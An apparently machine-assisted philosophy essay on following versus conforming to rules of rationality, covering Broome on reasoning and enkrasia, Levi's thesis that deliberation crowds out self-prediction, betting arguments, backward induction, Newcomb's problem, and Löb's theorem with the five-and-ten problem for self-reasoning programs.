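If this is right, at some point a person simply responds to what she believes, because she is disposed to. The walker might have a habit of taking her umbrella whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. With the first set of utilities, this habit matches expected utility theory exactly, although she never calculates anything.

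It is less clear whether she *follows* the theory or only conforms to it. One way to find out is to switch to the second set of utilities (2 for wet, 4 for encumbered, 8 for free and dry). Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 8 − 6p, where p is her credence in rain, so taking it is better only if p is above two thirds. At a credence of 0.6, her old habit produces the wrong act. If she would come to treat this as a mistake and change the habit, there is a good case that she was following the theory all along. If she would go on taking the umbrella whatever she cared about, her habit merely happened to agree with the theory.

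An agent's readiness to correct a habit is itself a disposition, and it too may work without her consulting it. This doesn't restart the regress, which arose because each step required her to accept something further, since a disposition can operate without her accepting anything more.

This also suggests why the guidance condition seemed attractive. We want to ask people for their reasons and criticise them for bad ones. For that, it seems to be enough that a person who learned what her reason was could stand by it or reject it, and that rejecting it would change what she did later. She need not have had the reason in mind when she acted.

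### Broome on reasoning

Reasoning seems to be something a person does, unlike a habit, which operates in her. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome tries to explain this difference without restarting Carroll's regress. In *Responses*, his replies to critics of the book, he starts from the idea that reasoning is a causal process in which some attitudes lead to a new one. But not every such process is reasoning. Seeing the sun set behind a tree on a hilltop might cause someone to remember that a building once stood there. One belief has caused another, but she has not reasoned from the first to the second.

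Broome says that a process is reasoning because the reasoner is disposed to work on the contents of her attitudes by following a rule. Perhaps she also needs a linking belief, a belief that her premises imply her conclusion, but this could serve as one more premise, as the Tortoise's C does. When the reasoning is about beliefs, Broome is willing to say that having the disposition amounts to having an implicit linking belief, but he does not think the belief is what makes the process reasoning. Similarly, he observes, every human being is a biped, but nobody has the right to vote because of it.

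Suppose that someone intends to raise money for famine relief, believes that the best means is to run a sponsored marathon, and so forms an intention to run by reasoning. In this practical case, the equivalent of Carroll's C would be that if she raises the money, and if running is the best means of doing so, then she runs. She may well not believe this, because she knows that she doesn't always take the best means to her ends. Even if she did believe it, the belief could just as easily lead her to *predict* that she will run as to intend to run. She might instead believe that rationality requires the intention, but children reason from ends to means before they have concepts like "rationality" and "requirement".

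This account works only if following a rule differs from merely behaving in accordance with it. Broome borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil answers "1004" when asked for 1000 + 2. The pupil might think addition stops at 1000 and be picking a number at random. Or he might think there is a right answer and that this is it. In the second case the answer *seems right* to him, and he recognises that he could be wrong and that it would make sense to check.

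If a person follows a rule as she understands it, whatever seems right to her would apparently be right, and she could never make a mistake. Broome solves this by looking at what would happen over many attempts. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers may get an answer that seems right and then get a different one when she checks. The right answer by her own rule is the one that would come up most steadily if she kept repeating the sum. Broome calls her tendency to reach it her steady disposition. A slip on one occasion departs from this disposition, so she can break the rule she follows, as the error condition requires.

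Paul Boghossian objects that this leaves only dispositions, and that something more is needed for a rule to guide anyone. Broome replies that only our circumstances and our dispositions cause our behaviour, so guidance has to be explained in terms of these. The reply seems fair, but the account has an odd consequence. A pupil who answered "1004" every time he checked would be wrong about addition, but on Broome's view he would be following his own deviant rule correctly rather than trying and failing to follow the ordinary one.

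Broome also allows that a being could be rational without reasoning, such as an imaginary angel whose attitudes stay coherent automatically. Boghossian denies that such an angel is fully rational, because it would not understand what its beliefs rest on. Broome answers that it might understand this and still not need to reason. If he is right, an agent can satisfy all the requirements of rationality without following a rule in his active sense.

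### Intending to do what one believes one ought to do

Broome's account began as an answer to a question about motivation: how does believing that you ought to do something bring you to intend to do it? According to Broome (2013), in *Enkrasia*, rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. He calls this requirement Enkrasia, after the Greek word for self-control, and warns that this wording is only rough. Broome (2015), in *Replies*, gives the exact version. Rationality requires of a person that, if at some time

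1. she believes that she herself ought that p,
2. she believes that p would come about because she intended it, if she did intend it at that time, and
3. she believes that p would fail to come about because she didn't intend it, if she did not,

then she intends at that time that p.

The phrase "ought that p" is deliberately ungrammatical, to make clear whose responsibility p is. The word "herself" matters too. If Letizia believes that the owner of a dead donkey ought to bury it, but doesn't know that she is the owner, she can fail to intend to bury it without being irrational. The second and third conditions are roughly that the agent believes p is up to her.

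An agent can easily violate enkrasia, the requirement to intend to do what she believes she ought to do. Wallace's midnight rum buyer violates it, though she does take the means to her end.

Many people automatically come to intend what they believe they ought to do. Someone comes to believe that she ought to take a break from work and simply finds herself intending to. Broome calls people with a strong disposition of this kind "sheep" and people without one "goats". But he thinks that a person can also form the intention herself by reasoning from "I ought to take a break" to "I shall take a break", where the second sentence expresses an intention. This is enkratic reasoning, and people who lack the disposition can use it to become more like those who have it.

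Garrett Cullity objects that the supposed rule of enkratic reasoning only forbids believing that you ought to do something while not intending to do it. That would not explain how people get out of this state. Broome answers that the objection would apply equally to ordinary inference. Nobody can start believing a conclusion just by deciding to, but a person can work through the premises and come to believe the conclusion as a result. He thinks intentions can form in the same way.

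This explains how a person *can* follow Enkrasia, but it doesn't guarantee that she will. Someone who believes she ought to take a break still has to do the reasoning, and may not. Broome's *Précis* (2015) of the book adds that correct reasoning is reasoning that rationality permits, not reasoning it requires. So a person who accepts Enkrasia and knows how to reason may still sit at her desk all afternoon, and someone who wants to ensure the break happens has to use other means.

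### Tying oneself to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, but he knows he won't be able to resist it. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he begs, and they tie him tighter and row on.

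Ulysses follows the instrumental principle when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. He has an end, he believes that he can achieve it only if he cannot steer the ship, and he takes the means. Once he is tied up, the ship's course still agrees with his plan but his attitudes don't. He now wants to go to the Sirens, and would if his hands were free. It would be strange to say that he is still following the plan, since his crew are making him conform to it.

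Enkrasia gives the same result in a different way. Suppose that while the Sirens are singing, part of Ulysses still believes that he ought to sail past. He knows that the crew will row past whatever he intends, so the third condition fails and Enkrasia doesn't require him to intend to sail past. The ropes have put him in a situation where the requirement doesn't apply, rather than helping him comply with it. In Levi's terms, sailing past is his only option, so a principle for choosing among options has nothing to rule out.

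The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song that would tempt them to row to the island. They still have the oars, so they can follow Ulysses's orders or break them. Much everyday self-control is more like the wax than the ropes. For example, a person who keeps no rum in the house is less tempted to drink but can still go out and buy some.

An agent that binds itself follows a principle at one time by arranging merely to conform to it later. Self-binding depends on the agent acting well at the earlier time, so it can't explain how anyone follows a principle in the first place. It also requires the agent to predict its later circumstances well. If a storm had blown up while Ulysses was tied to the mast, the ropes would have stopped him from steering the ship to safety.

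### Commitment and performance

Levi builds the gap between accepting a principle and complying with it into his account of what beliefs are, rather than trying to close it. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006) explains the problem that led him to this account. Levi holds that people should be able to justify changing their minds. Philosophers such as W. V. Quine take beliefs to be dispositions to behave in certain ways, which a person acquires in response to stimulation. But if a person has no control over which dispositions she acquires, it makes little sense to ask her to justify them.

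Levi distinguishes a person's commitment, which is what she has undertaken to believe, from her performance, which is how far her actual dispositions live up to that commitment. Olsson compares commitment to a promise, though he notes that Levi sees important differences. According to Levi, a person controls changes in her commitment, and these are the changes she may have to justify.

Olsson illustrates this with three cities. A woman believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg and has no view about where Helsinki is. She looks at a map and comes to believe that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. This is a change in commitment, and somebody could ask her to justify it, for instance by questioning whether the map is reliable. Her two commitments together entail that Nancy is south of Helsinki, so she is now committed to believing that too, even if it hasn't crossed her mind. When she later realises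 this, only her performance changes, because she is fulfilling a commitment she already had.

Levi's theory of how beliefs should change is entirely about commitments. It describes ideal states in which a person fulfils all her commitments, and specifies which of these states she should move to when she learns something or gives up a belief. Olsson compares this to classical thermodynamics, which studies systems in equilibrium. Levi leaves the question of how an actual person approaches such a state to a separate study of performance. Broome's account of reasoning could supply part of that study, since it covers typical reasoning such as working out that Nancy is south of Helsinki.

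The distinction allows a principle to bind an agent that is unable to comply with it. Levi mentions lack of calculating capacity, emotional storms and distraction as causes of failure. Suppose that the woman learns the order of a hundred cities from south to north. Ninety-nine facts about neighbouring cities on the list are enough to fix it, but they commit her to 4,950 comparisons between pairs of cities, and she will never think of most of them. As Hinzen remarks, commitments are by their nature compatible with failure, because a broken promise is still a promise. Similarly, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in a long tautology has a commitment to be certain of it, whether or not it could ever find the proof. (This assumes that "ought" does not imply "can", at least in any simple form.)

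Under the principle, such an agent ought to improve. According to Hinzen, the means Levi has in mind are therapy, training and prosthetic devices. Therapy suits the emotional storm, and practice in logic or arithmetic might help with distraction or slow calculation. The prosthetic devices presumably include pencil and paper or a calculator. None of these changes the agent's commitments. Levi distinguishes them from inquiry, which an agent needs when it has to decide whether to change its commitments.

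An agent can use some of these aids and still be following the principle, but not others. In Broome's example of the long column of numbers, the person may use a calculator, but she is still following the rule of addition because she chooses to add, suspects that she has pressed a wrong key, and checks the answer. A device that corrected her credences without her knowledge would be more like the ropes on Ulysses. She would have more of the beliefs she had undertaken to have, but she would have done nothing to bring this about.

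Levi and Broome also seem to disagree about constant mistakes. Suppose a man checks his credences repeatedly and is always content with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. For Broome, the man is following the rule that his steady disposition encodes, and by that rule he is doing fine. For Levi, he is committed to coherence and keeps failing to achieve it. Levi's view fits better with how we criticise people, since we would not excuse the man for making the same mistake every time. But Levi then has to explain what commits the man to coherence if nothing in his steady behaviour reflects that commitment.

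### Does a commitment make performance likelier?

Olsson objects that a theory of commitments is "empty" unless committing to believe something at least makes a person more likely to believe it. If people's commitments had no influence on their beliefs, a theory of which commitments to make would have no bearing on actual inquiry. Quine's followers would deny that deciding to believe something has any such influence, so Olsson thinks Levi's answer to them partly begs the question. He grants that the distinction makes good sense to anyone who already accepts this influence.

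Levi seems to accept something close to Olsson's condition. Hinzen reports that Levi too calls commitment without performance "empty", meaning that it must be possible to see the agent as trying to fulfil its commitments even if it fails. The condition is also fairly weak. It requires only that people live up to their commitments more often than they would without them, even if they usually fail. The woman with the map seems to meet it easily. After she accepts that Helsinki is north of Hamburg, she is much more likely to say, if asked, that Nancy is south of Helsinki.

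A follower of Quine could explain this without mentioning commitments. Looking at the map gave her one disposition, which made the other more likely. To answer him, Levi would need cases in which the undertaking itself makes a difference. Someone who has been putting off checking her credences may resolve to make them coherent, do the sum and revise them. Her resolution explains why she did the sum, which in turn explains why her credences changed. A Quinean will probably say that the resolution is just another disposition. Levi can accept that it has causes and effects like any other event and still hold that whether she lived up to it is a further question.

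The objection is harder to answer for particular commitments far beyond an agent's powers. Undertaking to believe every logical truth does not make someone more likely to recognise a tautology that is too long for her to read. If every commitment had to make its own fulfilment more likely, she would not be committed to believing that tautology. Levi could say that the condition applies to the undertaking as a whole, which makes her more likely to recognise shorter tautologies and to look for help with the rest. Similarly, a promise to repay a large debt can lead a debtor to pay the first few instalments even if she will never be able to pay them all.

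## Can an agent deliberate if it is sure it will choose rationally?

Levi's claim that norms for self-criticism cannot also be laws or blueprints depends on his view that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that no agent can predict a choice while it is still deliberating about it. But an agent that regarded the principles of rationality as laws about itself could use them to predict its own choice.

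*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016), which argues against Levi's view, describes a diner choosing between red and white wine. Her friends may be two-thirds confident that she will have the red. If Levi is right, she cannot rationally have any such credence herself until she stops deliberating.

### Weak and strong versions

Wolfgang Spohn defended a view of this kind in 1977 and Frederic Schick in 1979. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions:

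- **Weak thesis.** An agent does not give a credence of 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among.
- **Strong thesis.** An agent does not give any credences at all to the options it is choosing among.

Levi accepts the strong thesis but corrects the weak one. An agent choosing among infinitely many equally likely options would have to give each a credence of 0, but it would not have ruled any of them out. Levi's own weak thesis is that every option must be a serious possibility, meaning compatible with everything the agent fully believes. In a note to *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice*, he compares deliberation to rolling a die. A person about to roll takes for granted that the die can land on any of its six faces and will land on exactly one. Similarly, an agent can be certain that it will take one of its options, but not which one.

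Levi applies the thesis only to the choice an agent is making now. He accepts that an agent can predict its later choices just as it predicts other people's. Rabinowicz reports that Schick extends the weak thesis to later choices, because people can agonise over a choice long before they have to make it.

The strong thesis also rules out some credences about other things. In one of Hájek's examples, he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. Suppose he thinks his wife is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq and 10% likely to worry if he goes to Italy. If his overall credence that she will worry were 0.5, the laws of probability would fix x, his credence that he will go to Iraq, because 0.5 = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) only if x = 0.5. On the strong thesis, he therefore cannot have any definite credence about whether she will worry.

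### Levi's betting argument

Suppose an agent can choose *a*, which is worth 10 to it, or *b*, which is worth 4. Someone offers it, at price *p*, a bet that pays 1 if it chooses *a*. It now has four options.

| Option | Value at price p | Value at a price of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose *a* and buy the bet | 11 − p | 10.10 |
| Choose *a* and decline the bet | 10 | 10.00 |
| Choose *b* and buy the bet | 4 − p | 3.10 |
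| Choose *b* and decline the bet | 4 | 4.00 |

Levi reasons as follows:

1. At any price below 1, the agent does best to choose *a* and buy the bet. At any price above 1, it does best to choose *a* and decline. The most it would pay is therefore 1, the whole prize, so its betting rate for *a* (the price divided by the prize) is 1.
2. If credences are betting rates, the agent has a credence of 1 that it will choose *a*. Levi takes this to be absolute certainty, because the agent would pay exactly 1 and not a shade less.
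3. If the agent is certain that it will choose *a*, then *b* is not a serious possibility. By the weak thesis, *b* is not an available option.
4. The only available option is *a*, which is also the only admissible one, so the theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

The argument also covers ties. If *a* and *b* are equally good and *c* is worse, the agent's betting rate for "*a* or *b*" is 1, so *c* is unavailable and again only the admissible options remain.

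Levi does not think it is incoherent to have only one option. He thinks a theory of rational choice must sometimes exclude something the agent could have chosen, and he avoids the conclusion by denying that a deliberating agent has credences about its options. He says the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and admits that earlier versions did not make this explicit. An agent may have some other kind of credence about what it will do, but he thinks such credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

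His claim about laws and blueprints does not seem to need the bet. If the agent regards expected utility theory as a law that it always obeys, and knows that *a* is worth more than *b*, it can infer that it will choose *a*. The last two steps then apply as before. The bet adds an argument that any agent with credences about its options reaches the same position, even if it began with no opinion about its own rationality.

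### Does the bet measure a belief?

Spohn had already argued that betting rates make no sense for one's own acts. With the same numbers, suppose someone offers the agent a bet on *b*. If the bet costs 10 and pays 20, choosing *b* with the bet is worth 4 + 10 = 14, more than the 10 for *a*, so the agent buys the bet and chooses *b*. If the bet costs 1 and pays 2, choosing *b* with the bet is worth only 4 + 1 = 5, so the agent declines. The ratio of price to prize is one half in both cases, but the agent's decision depends on the net gain, so the agent has no betting rate for *b*.

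Rabinowicz replies that the agent should buy the first bet only if it is sure that it will then choose *b*. That seems to require certainty about its own rationality, which the weak thesis rules out for an agent that can work out which option is best.

He makes a similar objection to Levi. An agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Likewise, suppose the agent is only 90% confident that it will choose *a* after buying a bet on *a*. At a price of 0.95, the bet on its own has an expected value of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, and the agent should decline it.

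Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise in his example. The agent chooses the act and the bet together, and an option is something the agent is sure it will carry out if it chooses to. Levi agrees that the agent can have a credence about *a* if someone offers the bet separately, when *a* is not up to the agent. But then the agent is not deliberating about *a*, so the case is irrelevant to his thesis.

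This answer seems to protect the first step of the argument but weaken the second. If the agent controls whether it wins, its willingness to pay nearly the whole prize shows that it is willing to do *a*, but shows little about how likely it thought *a* was beforehand. Rabinowicz gives an example in which *a* and *b* are both worth 10, and the agent may buy a bet on one of them at 0.90. Betting on either option and then choosing it is worth 10.10. This is profitable at any price below 1, so the agent would have a betting rate of 1 for each option, although it cannot do both.

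Levi agrees that a credence of 1 in each of the tied options would be absurd. He replies that a tie fixes the betting rate only for "*a* or *b*", not for either option alone. But the comparison that fixed the price for *a* in the original case gives that same price for each tied option. If the comparison does not reveal a credence when the options are tied, it is hard to see why it should when one is better.

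Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the problem to how Frank Ramsey measures credences. Ramsey infers an agent's credences from its choices among gambles. Liu and Price compare these choices to a bank of switches that the agent can set as it likes. A gamble on how the agent will set a switch just adds a reward for setting it that way. Liu and Price conclude that an agent in Ramsey's model has no credences about its present options, but that the model is easy to extend. For example, the agent could carry a digital assistant that estimates what the agent will do, and a broader model could count these estimates as credences wherever the agent has none of its own.

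Rabinowicz also concedes that deliberating agents have no ordinary betting rates for their options. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates, and suggests a different test. The agent promises to either buy or sell a bet on *a*, with no idea which the other party will demand. The promise therefore gives it no extra reason to choose *a* or to avoid it. Suppose its credence in *a* is 0.7 and the bet pays 1. At a price of 0.6, it expects to gain 0.1 if it has to buy but lose 0.1 if it has to sell. It expects no loss either way only at 0.7, so a cautious agent makes the promise only at a price that matches its credence. The test depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Rabinowicz admits that the agent should refuse under Levi's own rule. He also admits that such complete ignorance of the other party's demand is rare. Still, the example makes it plausible that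 a credence about one's own act can be somehow connected with betting.

Even if such credences exist, Spohn and Levi doubt that they are useful. To calculate the expected utility of an act, the agent needs the probability of each outcome *if* it does the act, but not the probability that it will do it. Rabinowicz replies that an agent might sensibly spend less time on an unattractive option that it is very unlikely to choose. He also sees no reason for an agent to give up a harmless credence it already has. Spohn answered him privately that this treats decision theory as a theory of how deliberation proceeds, and he thinks decision theory is quite unsuited to that role.

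### Credences that vanish and return

The strong thesis requires an agent to lose credences and then get them back. In the afternoon, the diner may have a credence of 0.5 that she will order red wine. When she starts to deliberate at seven o'clock, that credence has to disappear, and when she decides on red, it has to return, presumably as 1. Hájek objects that this conflicts with the usual Bayesian view, on which people revise their credences in response to evidence. Starting to deliberate gives the diner no evidence against her earlier credence.

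He also finds it natural to have such credences during a long deliberation. For example, someone is choosing between jobs at two universities when one dean raises the offer by $10,000. Even if she has not decided yet, it seems reasonable for her to become more confident that she will take that job.

Hájek disputes Levi's argument, saying that a rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally. It may remember past lapses, or have only weak evidence that it is rational. If its credence that it will choose *a* is 0.95, then *b* is still a serious possibility, and the theory can prohibit choosing *b*.

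An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational. With the second set of utilities for the umbrella, the walker has to calculate and compare two figures, 4 and 4.4, before she knows that she ought to leave it at home. Most decisions that people find hard are probably like this, with many more figures to compare.

Levi could restrict his argument to agents that see at once which options are best. Hájek replies that such an agent does not deliberate, so the slogan should be that *rationality* crowds out deliberation. He cites Robert Stalnaker, who held that an agent that already knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would have no use for reasoning. If so, Levi's difficulty arises mainly for agents that need no guidance. A finite agent has to work out what the theory requires, and its options remain open while it does.

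### Having a credence and relying on it

In a reply to Hájek, the philosopher Katia Vavova describes the thesis as the claim that it is irrational to take predictions of one's own choice into account while deliberating. This differs from the strong thesis, since a person might have a credence about what she will do and still give it no weight in deciding.

James Joyce takes roughly this position. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), he argues that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes him as saying that it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But an agent can avoid the fallacy without giving up its credence about what it will do, because credences about acts "wash out" of the calculation of expected utility.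 Joyce goes further than Rabinowicz and holds that an agent's beliefs about its own acts are essential to its freedom.

Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. A man who has ordered red wine on every previous visit has good evidence that he will order it again, but he can set this aside and choose white. If he does, he has new and better evidence about what he will drink. Liu and Price therefore think Joyce and Levi agree on the main point and differ mostly over words. Joyce classes some states as beliefs that Ramsey would have classed as intentions.

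There may be exceptions to Joyce's rule about the fallacy. The blog post imagines a rebel called Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If Bob enjoys this, a prediction about what he will do seems to be a perfectly good reason for him to do something else. A machine that is otherwise 99% accurate will then fail if it has to show him its prediction. (A program that proves theorems about its own choice can run into a related difficulty.)

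Joyce's arguments mostly concern the strong thesis. Hieronymi (2026) attacks the weak one in a draft paper, *Prediction and Decision*. She imagines a woman whose best friend confidently predicts that she will decide to adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend completely, so she believes the prediction, but she has not yet made the decision because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she does not need to suspend her belief in the prediction. If anything, she becomes more confident that her friend knows her well.

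Hieronymi thinks that people confuse two senses in which the future can be open. A person making a decision must believe that the outcome depends on it, but she need not be uncertain about the outcome. If a genetic condition gives someone a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does, the outcome is uncertain but she has nothing to decide. The adoption is certain, but it still depends on the agent's decision. In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on self-prediction, though he defends a narrower limit on its use by people who expect to fail.

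### The premise that carries the conclusion

Levi needs to equate credences with betting rates to reach the strong thesis. Without that premise, an agent can have a credence of 0.9 that it will choose *a*, and nothing in the argument requires the credence to be 1. His claim about laws and blueprints depends on a different premise, that an option is not available to an agent if the agent is certain it won't take it.

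As Hájek points out, calling an option "available" usually means that the agent is able to take it. The diner is able to order the white wine even when she is certain she will order the red. If availability is ability, an agent that is certain it will choose *a* still has *b* available, and the theory still excludes *b* as inadmissible.

Levi could say that nobody can seriously weigh an option she is sure she won't take. This sounds right for the shot of petrol that Hájek adds to the wine list, which no diner will think about for long. But the woman considering adoption does seem to weigh her reasons. Rabinowicz also mentions Erik Carlson's point that someone may be sure she won't do something only because she doesn't expect to think about it, and may believe that she would do it if she thought about it. It would be odd to tell her that the option isn't available.

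Levi's conclusion therefore seems to depend on the weak thesis, and the case for that thesis is not strong. He is still partly right, because once an agent has worked out that *a* is best and is certain that it will choose *a*, the theory can only confirm its choice. But the theory may have guided the reasoning that made it certain. Levi's argument also applies only to how an agent sees its own present choice. An observer can use expected utility theory as a law to predict what the diner will order, and this does not interfere with her deliberation unless she hears of the prediction. Nor does an engineer's blueprint interfere with the deliberation of an agent built from it, if the agent knows nothing of the blueprint.

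### Players who know that they are rational

Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. This implies that each player knows she is rational. If she can also work out which of her moves are rational, she knows she will not make any others. On the weak thesis, those other moves are then not available to her, so Levi thinks game theorists cannot assume common knowledge of rationality among players who are still deliberating.

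Rabinowicz illustrates what such assumptions do with a game in which two players, X and Y, take turns to go up or down:

1. X moves first. If X goes down, the game ends and each player gets 9.
2. If X goes up, Y moves. If Y goes down, the game ends and each gets 0.
3. If Y goes up, X moves again. If X goes down, each gets 0, and if X goes up, each gets 10.

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. At the last move, X does better by going up, since 10 is more than 0. Y expects this and goes up too. X expects both moves, so X goes up at the start to get 10 instead of 9.

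This reasoning requires X to predict its own last move. Suppose X is sure that Y will go up, but has credence q that it will itself go up at the end. Going up at the start is then worth 10q, which is more than 9 only if q is above 0.9. If X is only 80% confident in its later rationality, it should take the 9.

Levi's version of the thesis allows this prediction, because X's last move is not one of the options it is choosing among at the start. Schick's extension to later choices would rule it out, which Rabinowicz considers a serious drawback. Levi's version does rule out X being certain, while deliberating about its first move, that it will go up. But backward induction does not need that certainty, because X can work out that going up is better and do it.

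For games in which everyone moves once, Rabinowicz adapts a proposal from Schick to replace common knowledge with mutual belief. Each player believes that everyone *else* is rational, believes that everyone believes this about everyone else, and so on. A player can then believe that her opponent considers her rational without having to believe it herself. This preserves much of the usual reasoning, since what she ought to do depends on what the others will do, not on a prediction of her own move.

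It is less clear how to save Robert Aumann's 1987 argument that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, in which they coordinate by acting on signals, as drivers do at traffic lights. Aumann assumes that the players start with the same credences about every combination of their moves. If a player has a credence of 0.4 that both will go up and 0.2 that she will go up and the other will go down, her credence that she will go up is 0.6. The strong thesis rules out such a credence, and Rabinowicz says he does not know whether Aumann's result holds without the assumption. If the strong thesis is false, as seems likely, the assumption does not need to be replaced.

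### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

Evidential decision theory values an act by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that the agent does it. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what an act can bring about. In a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce gives the formula

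U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does, and u(A, K) is the value of act A if K is true. The choice cannot affect what is already in the closed box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever her credence that the million is there.

Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. As he understands the story, the predictor's reliability is the probability that she takes one box *given* that it predicted she would. Evidential decision theory requires the reverse, the probability that it predicted one box given that she takes one. To derive this, she needs a credence about what it predicted. If she thinks it predicts one box half the time, the reverse probability is 0.99. If she thinks it does so only 1% of the time, the reverse probability is 0.5, and taking one box is worth only $500,000. But each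 of these credences also fixes her credence that she will take one box, at 0.5 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second. If deliberation crowds out prediction, she cannot have either credence about what it predicted.

Rabinowicz replies that she might have the reverse probability directly. For example, she could know that 99% of the people who took one box found the million, and she would then need no credence about what she will do. Levi agrees that a theory which uses only such conditional probabilities is compatible with his thesis. He rejects Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, which assigns a credence to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. But with only the conditional probabilities, evidential decision theory still seems to recommend one box and causal decision theory still seems to recommend both, so the strong thesis does not remove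 the conflict.

Jeffrey came to doubt that people who face Newcomb's problem really make a choice, because they know too much about how their acts correlate with the predictions to see themselves as free. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. She can create new evidence about her act by deciding, and this evidence can outweigh the correlations she already knew about. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

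In other cases, causal decision theory seems to need credences about one's own acts. Allan Gibbard and William Harper describe a man who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and who knows that Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. Suppose escaping is worth 10 to him and meeting Death is worth 0. If he is 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should be about 80% confident that Death is there, so staying in Damascus is worth about 8 and going to Aleppo about 2. But as he inclines towards staying, he becomes more confident that Death is in Damascus, and Aleppo starts to look better. Joyce insists that causal decision theory does not require agents to predict their own acts. Hájek argues that it does in cases like this one, because a man with no credence about where he will go could have no credence about where Death is, and the theory could not assign a value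 to either city.

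## What goes wrong when a program reasons from proofs about its own choice?

A computer program can contain a copy of its own source code and prove theorems about what that code will do. If it chooses by comparing what it can prove about each act, the theory of rational choice is also its mechanism, and it can use the theory to predict its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such a program that takes a $5 bill when it could have taken a $10 bill, without making any mistake in logic.

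### Löb's theorem

The result depends on a theorem about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so a system of axioms for arithmetic can prove statements about programs and about provability. The usual system is Peano arithmetic. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". The logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to the claim that it is itself provable. Is it provable? As an article in Inference recounts, Martin Löb answered the question by proving a general theorem, which he published in 1955:

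If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

The system can also prove this about itself, which in symbols is □(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P, the statement that P is true if it is provable, only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to prove □P → P for every P, since whatever it proves is true. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the theorem with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. If the hypothesis is false, a system that could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, and so would prove something false.

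The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb Conditions. First, if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, the system proves that if an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half. Third, the system proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable. Now take a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", and suppose that the system proves □P → P.

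1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 1 and the second condition.
3. □L → □P, because □L implies □□L by the third condition.
4. □L → P, because □P → P by assumption.
5. L, because line 4 is the right-hand side of line 1.
6. □L, because the system has just proved L.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

The conditions also look reasonable for an ideal agent's beliefs, but an agent would end up believing everything if it met them, could form sentences like L, and trusted all its own beliefs to be true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including some that game theorists use, become inconsistent in this way.

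### The five-and-ten problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, studied such problems for years. In its *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that Löb's theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

In the five-and-ten problem, a program A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. A second program, U, stands for the universe. It pays 5 if A takes the $5 and 10 if A takes the $10. A has the source code of both programs and works as follows:

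- It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes the $5, U pays x, and if A takes the $10, U pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5.
- Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect A to find no proof that the $5 is better. But let P be the sentence "if A takes the $5, U pays 5, and if A takes the $10, U pays 0". The system can reason like this:

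1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then A's search finds a proof with x greater than y, so A takes the $5.
3. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the $10. In the logic that A uses, a conditional is true whenever its antecedent (the "if" part) is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

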